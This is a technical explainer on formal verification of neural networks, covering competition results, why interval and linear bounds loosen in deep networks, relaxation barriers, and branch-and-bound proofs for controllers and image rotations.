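| Benchmark | Inputs | SuperSimple | Agate | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN |
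|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 54 | 85 | 139 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 161 | 162 | 387 | 418 |
| Digits and small photographs | 784 or 3,072 | 21 | 0 | 24 | 25 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 120 | 0 | 118 | 121 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 0 | not entered | 88 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 0 | not entered | 75 | 139 |

On the malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved all but one of the properties that α,β-CROWN proved. Although these networks have thousands of inputs, a good bound was enough to settle almost every property without a search. The last two benchmarks are different because their creators removed the properties that basic CROWN bounds could prove. SuperSimple proved nothing on either, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties on the first and 139 on the second. Neuron splitting probably explains much of this difference, but α,β-CROWN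 also has tighter bounds.

Agate proved 254 properties in the competition, none of them on a benchmark with more than 100 inputs. It also proved nothing on some benchmarks with six inputs or fewer, so the number of inputs is not the only reason for its failures. Its developer describes it as an early version.

Even the best verifier leaves some image problems unsettled. Ladner and colleagues report a separate test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be robust and easier to certify. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network, and it timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5 per cent.

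The rate varied widely between the networks. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it was 6.6 per cent for the standard network and 14.3 per cent for a wider one. At 8/255, it was 1.3 per cent for both networks trained for that radius. The competition used 60 of these problems, more of them slow than fast. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16.

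## Why the bounds become too loose in deep networks

Neuron splitting works well when a few splits on each branch raise the lower bound above zero. In a deep network, a few splits are often not enough, because each layer can add error to the bounds of later layers. Part of this error comes from treating neurons that share inputs as independent, and part comes from replacing unstable neurons with linear bounds.

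### Dependence lost between layers

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. Each of its ten layers computes the sum and the difference of the two values it receives, so its weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layers also add constants large enough to keep every ReLU active. Apart from these constants, two layers in a row give

(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

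Each pair of layers therefore doubles both values, so ten layers multiply them by 32. Suppose the last layer has no ReLU and its constant makes the first output f = 32x₁ + 64. If f is the margin, its smallest value is 32.

Interval arithmetic adds the half-widths of both inputs at every layer, so the computed half-width doubles each time. The true half-width doubles only every two layers.

| Layers | True half-width | Computed half-width | Excess factor |
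|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

After ten layers, the computed lower bound on f is 64 − 1,024 = −960. For a square cell of half-width r beside the edge x₁ = −1, where the margin is smallest, the bound is 32 − 992r. Dividing each input's range into 32 equal parts makes r = 1/32 and raises this bound to 1, so a uniform grid needs 1,024 cells. With 20 layers and the margin 1,024x₁ + 2,048, the same calculation gives 1,024 parts per input, or about a million cells.

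A search that always halves the longest edge can use larger cells where x₁ is larger, but with ten layers it still needs 512 cells. Many of its cuts divide the range of x₂, even though x₂ has no effect on f.

In a two-dimensional example, each layer rotates the square of possible values by 45 degrees and enlarges it. Interval arithmetic encloses the tilted square in an upright one with twice the area, and the next layer rotates that larger square. This is called the wrapping effect in interval analysis.

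Linear bounds avoid this looseness. No neuron in this network is unstable, so the backward pass multiplies the matrices together before it uses any ranges. It recovers f = 32x₁ + 64 and finds the exact minimum of 32 without cutting the cell. Even the product of the layers' Euclidean norms is good enough here. Each layer stretches every distance by exactly √2, so the product gives a lower bound of 64 − 32√2, or about 18.7.

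Wider layers make the bounds from interval arithmetic looser. With four inputs and the corresponding 4 by 4 matrix of plus and minus ones, ten layers give an excess factor of 1,024 instead of 32. Trained networks have less regular weights, but their signs are also mixed, so contributions along different paths partly cancel. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it adds the contributions' absolute values.

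### How instability spreads

Linear bounds lose this advantage once neurons become unstable. Take again the identical units p and q, both max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1, and let a neuron in the next layer receive z = p − q + 0.3. Since p and q are equal, z is always 0.3, but the best linear relaxation allows p − q to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, so the computed range of z is −0.2 to 0.8. The neuron r = max(0, z) is always active, but the verifier has to treat it as unstable because this range crosses zero.

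Suppose the same layer also contains s = max(0, z + 1), which is active throughout. The difference s − r is always 1. The lower bound a backward pass gives for this difference depends on the limits the program has already computed for z.

| Limits used for z | State of r | Largest gap in the triangle | Lower bound on s − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: always 0.3 | active | 0 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation: −0.2 to 0.8 | unstable | 0.16 | 0.8 |
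| Plain intervals: −0.7 to 1.3 | unstable | 0.455 | 0.475 |

A wider range for z raises the upper line that replaces r, which lowers the lower bound on s − r. In the next layer, a neuron with input s − r − 0.9 always receives 0.1, but with the limits in the second row, its computed range starts at −0.1. It therefore counts as unstable too, and its triangle adds more error.

The search may have to split each unstable neuron. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, splitting works well on smaller networks with few unstable neurons. In larger networks, and in those not trained to be easy to certify, each split achieves less because so many other neurons remain unstable, and loose bounds make this worse.

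### Recomputing the limits in smaller cells

Splitting the range of x at zero removes the looseness in this example. In each half, p and q are stable, z is exactly 0.3, r is active and the bound on s − r is 1. The verifier gets this result only if it recomputes the limits of the hidden neurons. If it narrows the range of x but keeps the old triangles, the point x = 0, p = 0, q = 0.5 is still feasible in the linear program, and the bound stays at 0.8.

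Bunel and colleagues measured this effect on two trained networks. They repeatedly shrank a box around the point where the output was smallest. At each size, they computed one lower bound by rebuilding the entire relaxation and another by changing only the input ranges. Rebuilding gave the tighter bound on both networks, but the advantage was greater on the ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers, than on a collision-detection network with two.

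Planet and reluBaB split neurons in the same way and use the same triangles, but only reluBaB recomputes all the limits after every split. On ACAS Xu, reluBaB clearly outperformed Planet, even though it took more than a thousand times as long on each subproblem. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to the recomputed limits, although the two programs also used different solvers. On the shallow collision-detection network, reluBaB was much slower than the other methods.

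### The convex relaxation barrier

Recomputing the limits makes the triangles smaller, but for given limits, a triangle is already the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) A method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region, using only the range of its input z, therefore cannot give tighter bounds than a linear program with all the triangles, provided that linear programs also compute the limits of the hidden neurons.

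*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) brought the existing verifiers of this kind into one framework and computed the best bound it allows. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time and covered MNIST and CIFAR image classifiers, some trained normally and some trained to be robust.

For each network, there is a gap between what a fast verifier can prove safe and what an attack can show to be unsafe. Salman and colleagues found that even the best bound the relaxation allows did not narrow this gap significantly. The relaxation itself was too loose, so faster computers or better solvers would not have helped much.

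The barrier applies to a bound over a single cell. No relaxation that treats p and q separately can raise the lower bound on p − q above −0.5, but cutting the cell once raises it to 0. Branch and bound can always overcome the barrier this way, though a deep network may require too many cuts.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The paper also proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of on the order of 1/α points, separated by a distance of 2, such that for any such network, interval analysis cannot prove that it classifies all of them robustly at radius α.

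Regions of radius α around these points do not overlap, so the task does not rule out a robust classifier. The theorems hold for every choice of weights, so no training method can avoid them. However, they concern interval analysis without cuts. With enough cuts, plain intervals come as close as needed to the true output range.

### Tighter relaxations of one or several neurons

The barrier assumes that the relaxation uses only the neuron's total input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with a tighter relaxation that still treats each neuron separately. The idea is to use the separate inputs that make up z. Take the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle's upper line is

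(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1,

which equals 1 at the corner (1, −1), where the neuron's value is 0. But the neuron can never exceed x₁ + 1, because x₂ is at most 1, and for the same reason it can never exceed x₂ + 1. At that corner the second limit is 0, which is exact. The triangle's line is only the average of these two limits. The paper's fast algorithm surpassed the best bound that triangles allow.

This does not help with p and q, because each depends on the single input x. They need a condition that links them, such as p − q ≥ 0, which holds for every x. A backward pass can include it in the same way that β-CROWN includes the conditions from neuron splits. For any γ ≥ 0,

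p − q ≥ (p − q) − γ(p − q),

and with γ = 1 the right-hand side is exactly 0.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* presents MN-BaB, a verifier based on this principle. MN-BaB computes linear conditions on groups of neurons, gives each condition its own γ, and adjusts all the γ values by gradient steps on a graphics processor. It also uses the conditions with a large effect on the bound to choose which neuron to split next. Each subproblem takes longer to bound, but the search needs far fewer of them. On challenging networks, the paper reports certified accuracy up to 28 per cent higher than that of earlier verifiers.

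Computing joint conditions for every neuron takes a long time in a large network. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* computes them for only a small selection of neurons. It selects them using rules designed for choosing which neurons to split, since those rules already identify neurons whose separate relaxations are too loose. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49 per cent more robustness problems on MNIST networks, and its running time fell by 17 per cent.

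Even a perfect joint relaxation of each layer can fail. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the first layer compute p = max(0, x) and n = max(0, −x). Let the rest of the network compute the margin

f = |p − n| − (p + n) + 0.1.

One of p and n is always zero, so |p − n| equals p + n and the margin f is always 0.1. But (p, n) can be (1, 0) or (0, 1), so any convex region that contains all its possible values also contains the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where f is −0.9. A verifier that passes a convex region from one layer to the next therefore cannot prove this property, however tight the region is. A single split at x = 0 is enough to prove it, which is why MN-BaB combines joint relaxations with a search.

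### Cutting planes and semidefinite bounds

Ladner and colleagues list two cutting-plane methods in α,β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN (2022) adds general linear conditions to the backward pass, and BICCOS (2024) infers such conditions from the results of branch and bound.

Suppose the search has proved that no counterexample has neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive. If s is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, every remaining counterexample must satisfy

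s₁ + (1 − s₂) ≤ 1, which means s₁ ≤ s₂.

A relaxation allows s₁ and s₂ to be fractions, so this condition, once proved, can tighten the bound in many parts of the search tree, even in branches where the search has split neither neuron.

Semidefinite bounds start from a different description of the ReLU. The equation p = max(0, z) is equivalent to three conditions:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ z and p(p − z) = 0.

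The last condition contains the products p² and pz. A semidefinite relaxation treats every such product as a separate unknown and arranges them all in a matrix. It requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which is true of any matrix built from real products. Because the matrix also contains products of different neurons, the relaxation can capture how those neurons vary together. But the matrix has a row for every neuron, so a network with 10,000 neurons needs a matrix with 100 million entries.

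SDP-CROWN (2025) brings some of this precision to the much faster backward pass. For a colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, it can tighten the relaxation by a factor of up to about 55, but only when the input region is a ball rather than a box-shaped cell.

### Training networks that are easy to bound

Developers can also change the network instead of the verifier. In interval-bound training, the program computes interval bounds over a box around each training image and adjusts the weights to raise the lower bound on the margin. This discourages the large, cancelling weights of the ten-layer example. But it limits what the network can learn, so accuracy on unperturbed images falls.

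The six image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe show the size of this loss. α,β-CROWN timed out on 5 per cent of the problems for these networks. All six were trained with MTL-IBP, which combines interval-bound training with training on attacked images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe at the stated radius.

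| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% |

Networks trained only for accuracy can classify more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks trained for certification at a radius of two grey levels are at least ten percentage points less accurate, and at eight grey levels the gap is almost 40 points. Even then, the verifier can certify only about a third of the images at the larger radius.

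At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. This may be due to the verifier's time limit rather than to lower robustness, because α,β-CROWN timed out on more than twice as many of the wide network's images. If all the images that timed out were safe, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent and the standard one 72.62 per cent. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck for further progress in this kind of training.

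### The largest networks verified so far

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The table compares α,β-CROWN's results on VGG-16 with its results on three groups of smaller image classifiers.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
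| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The smallest networks had the most unsettled properties, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. When only a few pixels can change, few neurons are likely to be unstable. Ladner and colleagues do not give the radii for these properties, so the perfect result on them does not show that verifiers can certify VGG-16 at the radii usual for smaller networks. Kaulen and colleagues reported that VGG-16 was also the largest network in the 2025 competition.

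The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers are a harder test. They have 17 to 19 convolutional layers plus two further layers, and their easiest properties had been filtered out.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are difficult for another reason: they contain functions such as softmax, which are never exactly linear, however small the cell. The networks in the transformer benchmark had to be shrunk to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The perturbation radius is 1/255, a single grey level. The benchmark excludes properties that were easy to prove or refute.

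Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. False proofs could have gone undetected, because the filtering also removed most of the cases that could expose them. On other benchmarks, the organisers counted ten results from ACT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The largest language models now have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Verification research has so far mostly focused on much smaller language models and on parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. An attention layer determines how strongly each word in a text influences the others.

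The paper reports tests of the first layer on 480 queries from five text samples, then extends the method to the second layer. Computing the bounds takes about a second per sample. CROWN gave better results than interval arithmetic on small models but worse ones on GPT-2, so a method's advantage on a small network may not carry over to a large one.

These certificates cover one layer's behaviour and do not show that the model's final output is safe. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually scale to large networks by giving sound but incomplete answers.

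## Where few inputs make the search practical: controllers and image transformations

Dividing input ranges works best when a network has few inputs, as ACAS Xu does with five. Many networks that control machines also have few inputs, because a handful of numbers such as position, speed and tilt describe the machine's state. An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs. But if the image may only rotate, shift or change size, one to four numbers determine every pixel, and the search can divide the ranges of those numbers instead.

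### What a Lyapunov function proves

A controller reads the current state x and outputs an action, such as how hard to run each motor. The action and the machine's equations of motion determine the state one time step later, next(x). Engineers usually want the machine to settle at a resting state, such as hovering in place. Checking this by following every path until it settles would take infinitely many steps.

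A Lyapunov function V reduces the problem to a single step. It assigns each state a number that behaves like energy: zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. Suppose that every step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(next(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

Then V shrinks towards zero and the system approaches its resting state. With κ = 0.1, V falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps.

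The condition usually holds only in some region around the resting state, for example where V(x) is below a threshold ρ. That region is seldom a box, but the verifier accepts only boxes. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues therefore enclose the region in a box and ask the verifier to prove that every x in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the region;
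- V falls by the required fraction and next(x) is still in the box.

From any state inside the region, the system then moves to another state inside it with a smaller V, so it never leaves. Requiring V to fall throughout the box would be simpler, but the proof would often fail in the corners even when the controller works well near the resting state.

### A small example

Take a system with one state variable x, which grows by 20 per cent per step if left alone. A controller can push it back towards zero by at most 1 per step. For positive x, this gives

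next(x) = 1.2x − min(x, 1),

and the negative side is its mirror image. Let V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.1 and ρ = 3, and let the box run from −6 to 6. With linear relaxation, the search needs three cuts. The table shows the whole box and the positive side.

| Cell | What the bounds prove | Action |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to 6 | neither condition | cut at 0 |
| 0 to 6 | neither condition | cut at 3 |
| 3 to 6 | V is at least 3 | prune |
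| 0 to 3 | V falls by at least a tenth, and next(x) stays in the box | prune |

The search has proved that the system settles from any start between −3 and 3. The system actually settles from any start between −5 and 5, because the push of 1 exactly cancels the growth at x = 5. The certificate covers a smaller range because it requires V to fall by at least a tenth per step. Between 10/3 and 5, V still falls, but more slowly than that.

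At the resting state, V and its next value are both zero, so the margin is also zero and the search may never finish. α,β-CROWN accepts only strict inequalities for outputs, so Li and colleagues use a tolerance in their code example, which has two state variables between −2 and 2. The verifier has to prove that V(next(x)) − 0.9V(x) is below 0.000001. This no longer guarantees that V reaches zero, because V could stop falling at 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, where the required decrease of 0.1V equals the tolerance.

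### The Van der Pol oscillator

The tutorial also works through the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. It moves in continuous time, so V has to fall at every instant rather than from one step to the next. The rate at which V changes is

slope of V along x₁ × speed of x₁ + slope of V along x₂ × speed of x₂.

V is itself a neural network, so its slopes can be computed with the chain rule. α,β-CROWN adds the operations for this computation to the network, then bounds the whole expression as it would any other.

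To avoid the resting state, Li and colleagues exclude a small region around it where V is below c₁. The verifier must prove that V decreases wherever V is between c₁ and a larger number c₂, and that the motion never points out of the box where V is at most c₂ on the box's surface. Every path that starts with V at most c₂ then enters the small region in finite time and stays there.

If α,β-CROWN can't verify a cell, it usually chooses which input variable to split using a score much like ReluVal's. The score for each variable is the slope of the cell's linear lower bound along that variable, multiplied by the cell's width in that direction.

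The same method can prove other properties, some of which require searching over more coordinates. A barrier function shows that a system never leaves a safe set, and checking one again requires searching only over the states. To allow for disturbances such as wind, the search must also cover every possible disturbance. A proof of contraction, which means that neighbouring paths converge, concerns pairs of states, so it doubles the number of coordinates.

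### Training controllers for the verifier

A quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and the rates at which these three change. Zhou and colleagues found that proving such a quadrotor settles can still take billions of cells. The time the proof takes also depends on how the controller was trained.

A common training method searches for states that violate the Lyapunov condition and adjusts the controller and the Lyapunov function V to correct them. This can remove every violation that an attack can find and still leave bounds so loose that the proof needs a huge number of cells. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces CT-BaB, a method that trains on the bounds themselves instead.

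1. Divide the box of states into a coarse grid of cells.
2. For each cell, compute a guaranteed upper bound on how badly any state in it violates the condition.
3. Adjust the weights of the controller and V to lower these bounds, and also to correct the worst violations that an attack finds.
4. Cut every cell whose bound still allows a violation, and repeat from step 2.

To choose a cut, the program tries cutting along each coordinate and picks the one with the lowest total loss over the two halves. Later changes to the weights can invalidate the proof for a cell, so the program may have to cut that cell again. Another term in the training loss rewards a large region. Without it, training could satisfy the condition trivially by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere, which would leave almost no states in the region.

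Training may leave some cells unproved. α,β-CROWN then runs the full verification, starting from the cells that training produced. Shi and colleagues compared the results for the planar quadrotor with those of the best earlier method, which trained on counterexamples.

| What the controller sees | Verification time, earlier method | Verification time, CT-BaB | Size of certified region, relative to earlier method |
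|---|---|---|---|
| The full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Sensor readings only | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

The second problem is harder because the controller has to estimate the state, so the search must also cover possible errors in that estimate. Some of the speedup comes from starting the verifier with CT-BaB's training cells rather than from better networks. Li and colleagues report a smaller speedup for the quadrotor, where certified training can make the model five times faster to verify.

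All these proofs assume the equations of motion are correct. If the real quadrotor is heavier than the modeled one, the certificate does not apply to it.

### Why errors grow over time

Some requirements concern a whole manoeuvre, not just the single step covered by a Lyapunov proof. For example, a vehicle may have to reach a goal within 50 steps without entering a forbidden area. The verifier then has to bound where the vehicle can be after each step. It can treat the manoeuvre as one deep network made of 50 copies of the controller and the equations of motion.

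The simplest method encloses the possible states after each step in a box and starts the next step from that box. The bounds loosen at every step because an upright box fits a tilted set poorly, the same wrapping effect that occurs between the layers of a network. If each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 20 per cent, the true half-width of a square of possible states falls from 1 to about 0.01 after 20 steps, but the computed half-width grows to almost 12.

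Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this error with a search called CLIPPER. It can carry linear functions of the starting state through all the time steps, which preserves relations between variables and across time. This takes more computation, so CLIPPER uses boxes by default and switches to the linear functions when the boxes are too loose for a proof.

CLIPPER can also divide the states at any time step, whereas an ordinary input cut divides only the starting states. For example, it can divide the states the vehicle might be in at step 15 by whether the heading is above or below 30 degrees, then recompute the bounds for later steps from the smaller set in each case. It can also split the controller's neurons, and it scores both kinds of split by how strongly the final bound depends on the quantity being split.

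Akinwande and colleagues measured the benefit of cutting at later steps by giving the search 96 cells on each of two benchmarks. Allowing cuts at any step, rather than only in the starting states, made the final set of states 1.4 times smaller in volume on one benchmark and 1.7 times smaller on the other. The search took 25 and 15 per cent longer, respectively.

They then compared CLIPPER with five other programs on 12 problems from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition for verifying control systems. The table gives times in seconds for some of the problems, and a dash means the program failed or its bounds were too loose.

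| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – |

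CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 problems, CORA eight and immrax seven. Four of the 12 requirements are false, including the one for the airplane, so for those the programs only computed which states the system could reach. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true requirements.

CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues suggest this is because the set of possible states rotates as the vehicle turns. CORA can describe a tilted set, whereas CLIPPER returns an upright box for each step and needs more cuts to make up for the looser fit.

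A problem with few state variables can still be hard. None of the programs could settle the docking problem, which has four. The results apply to a version of each system that moves in fixed time steps, so they do not cover what happens between steps.

### Searching backwards from a failure

An engineer may ask which starting states lead to a particular outcome, such as a fall, instead of where a system can go. *BernBRS*, by Albool and Shoukry (2026), describes a search that produces an inner set, whose states all lead to the outcome, and an outer set, which contains every state that leads to it. The search settles a cell when bounds show that all or none of the cell's states lead to the outcome. It divides the other cells or splits neurons within them.

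The networks in *BernBRS* use smooth polynomials instead of ReLUs, so a neuron's relaxation error shrinks with the square of its input range, and halving the range removes about three quarters of the error. Halving a network input narrows the ranges of many neurons at once, but each by much less. If all d inputs contribute equally to every neuron, the ranges shrink by a factor of 1 − 1/(2d), and the cut removes

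1 − (1 − 1/(2d))²

of the total error. The program compares the two estimates and makes the better split. Under this assumption, splitting a single neuron is better only if that neuron causes more than a certain share of the total error.

| Inputs | Error removed by one input cut | Share one neuron must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 58% |
| 5 | 19% | 25% |
| 17 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 784 | 0.13% | 0.17% |

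With two inputs, splitting an input's range is almost always better than splitting a neuron, but with 784 inputs, splitting a neuron is better even if that neuron causes only 1/500 of the error.

Albool and Shoukry also tested an older method that splits only inputs, on image classifiers with the same kind of smooth neurons. In 108 runs with a median of 4,095 splits, it certified no inner set, and in 105 runs its outer set was the entire starting box. BernBRS took about the same time, made about 400 splits, and certified inner sets that covered on average between 2 and 85 per cent of the true set, depending on the network.

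Albool and Shoukry's control example is HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. The trained controller let it fall in eight of 50 runs. For five of the falls, they computed which states up to 20 steps (one second) earlier lead to the fall, replacing the simulator's equations with linear approximations around the recorded path. The certificates hold only for this simplified model, so they checked the states predicted to lead to a fall by replaying them in the original simulator.

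### Bounding the probability of failure

Some requirements allow rare failures. For these, the search by Boetius and colleagues computes an upper bound on the probability of failure from the cells it has proved safe and a lower bound from the cells it has proved unsafe. It next splits the unsettled cells with the highest probability, because settling them would narrow the gap between the bounds the most.

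It can also check statements that combine several probabilities. One test of fairness in hiring requires the acceptance rate of a disadvantaged group to be at least 80 per cent of the advantaged group's rate. Suppose the search has bounded the first rate between 0.30 and 0.34 and the second between 0.35 and 0.37. The ratio is then at least 0.30/0.37, or about 0.81, so the program can stop before computing either rate exactly. In less than a minute, it solved problems of this kind that the earlier program FairSquare had not solved in 15 minutes.

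Computing the exact share of a region that is unsafe is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Boetius and colleagues prove that their search always finishes if it cuts every input often enough, if the combined requirement does not hold with exact equality, and if inputs exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe have probability zero. They do not account for rounding errors when adding probabilities.

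### Searching over rotations and shifts

To prove that a classifier recognises a stop sign at every rotation up to 10 degrees, a verifier could search a box that has one coordinate per pixel and contains all the rotated images. The box would also contain a vast number of images that no rotation can produce, and the search would have to split it along thousands of coordinates.

It is better to treat the angle as the only input. Let image(κ) be the picture after a transformation with parameters κ, such as an angle, two shifts and a change of size. Here κ no longer stands for a rate of decrease. The function to bound is

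f(image(κ)),

where f is the classifier's margin. The search covers the transformation space, as the matching search did in the 1990s, and looks for a placement at which the classifier fails. Dividing each range into 20 parts gives 20 cells for a rotation and 160,000 for all four parameters, whether the image has 784 pixels or 150,000.

The verifier needs a bound for every angle in a cell, so it first has to bound how each pixel changes.

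### How one pixel changes

To compute a pixel of the rotated image, a program finds the point of the original image that rotates onto it. This point usually lies between four pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of their brightness, a method called bilinear interpolation. A pixel's weight is

(1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance).

Suppose the point is a quarter of the way from column 10 to column 11 and halfway between two rows. The two pixels in column 10 get a weight of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 each, and those in column 11 get 0.125 each. If column 10 is black (0) and column 11 is white (1), the new pixel has a brightness of 0.25.

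As the angle changes, the point moves from one group of four pixels to the next, and the brightness curve can have a kink at each crossing. In an MNIST image, a corner pixel is about 19 pixels from the centre, so rotating the image by 18 degrees moves the corresponding point by about 6 pixels. The brightness may rise and fall several times along the way.

The simplest approach gives each pixel a fixed range, but this ignores that one angle determines all the pixels. Balunović and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with DeepG, which bounds each pixel above and below by linear functions of the transformation's parameters.

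A shift shows the difference. Take a row of pixels that is black up to column 3 and white from column 4 onwards, and shift it to the right by t, where t lies between 0 and 2. The new brightness is

- max(0, 1 − t) in column 4;
- min(1, 2 − t) in column 5.

Suppose the margin is the brightness of column 5 minus that of column 4, plus 0.2. Column 5 is never darker than column 4, so the true minimum is 0.2. With fixed ranges, each pixel can be anything from 0 to 1, so the lower bound is −0.8. With linear limits, column 5 is at least 1 − t/2 and column 4 is at most 1 − t/2. The two limits cancel, so the bound is exactly 0.2. Fixed ranges also give 0.2 if the search first splits the range of t at 1, because one of the two pixels is then constant in each half.

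In a real network, the backward pass goes one step further than usual and replaces each pixel with its lower or upper limit, as it does with neurons. This leaves a linear function of the few parameters.

### Making the limits tighter and safe

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side of the curve instead of one. At each point, the lower limit is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper limit is the lowest of the upper lines. In column 4, the lower lines 0 and 1 − t together reproduce the curve max(0, 1 − t) exactly, which no single line can do.

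The curve bends upwards there, so the best upper limit of this kind is the straight line between its ends, 1 − t/2, and more lines would not improve it. This leaves a gap of 0.5 at t = 1, as with the triangle around a ReLU, and only cutting the range of t can remove that gap.

To find the lines, Batten and colleagues compute the pixel's brightness at randomly chosen parameter values. A linear program then finds the line that comes closest to these samples on average without rising above any of them. The line may still rise above the true brightness between samples. In column 4, if the samples are t = 0.5 and t = 1.5, the best line is 0.75 − 0.5t. At t = 1 this gives 0.25, but the true brightness is 0.

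A branch-and-bound search corrects this. It looks for the largest amount by which the line rises above the curve, using a Lipschitz constant to bound this amount in each cell of parameters. In the example, the line changes by 0.5 per unit of t and the brightness by at most 1, so their difference changes by at most 1.5. The search bounds the difference in a cell by evaluating it at the centre and adding 1.5 times the cell's half-width. After enough cuts, it might establish that the line is at most 0.26 too high. Lowering the line by 0.26 gives 0.49 − 0.5t, a valid lower limit for every t.

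Of the methods described here, this step is the closest to the original matching search. Both search the transformation space and bound a cell from the value at one point, using a limit on the rate of change that does not depend on a network's weights. At the corner of an MNIST image, for example, brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 changes by at most about 0.47 per degree of rotation. But matching needs only one search for the whole template, while this step needs separate bounds for every pixel. With two lines bounding each pixel's value from below and two from above, a digit needs 4 × 784 = 3,136 lines. These lines do not depend on the network, so the program can reuse them for any classifier of the same image.

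Batten and colleagues prove that their bounds are tighter than those of earlier approaches, which are special cases of their method. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method settled up to 32 per cent more cases. Mohapatra and colleagues instead express the transformation as extra layers at the front of the network, so that an ordinary verifier can process it. According to Batten and colleagues, this gives looser bounds. Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many random variations of the image, provides certificates that hold only with a stated probability.

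### What a certificate for rotation does not cover

Such a certificate applies to one original image and the transformations in its model. Batten and colleagues can include uniform changes of brightness and contrast, which add two parameters. The model does not cover blur, shadows, reflections, objects in front of the sign, or changes of viewpoint that distort the perspective.

Even a pure rotation of a stored image only approximates what a tilted camera would record. The rotation averages neighbouring pixels, whereas the camera measures light from the scene directly. The two images can differ slightly at every edge, so a proof for one does not strictly apply to the other.

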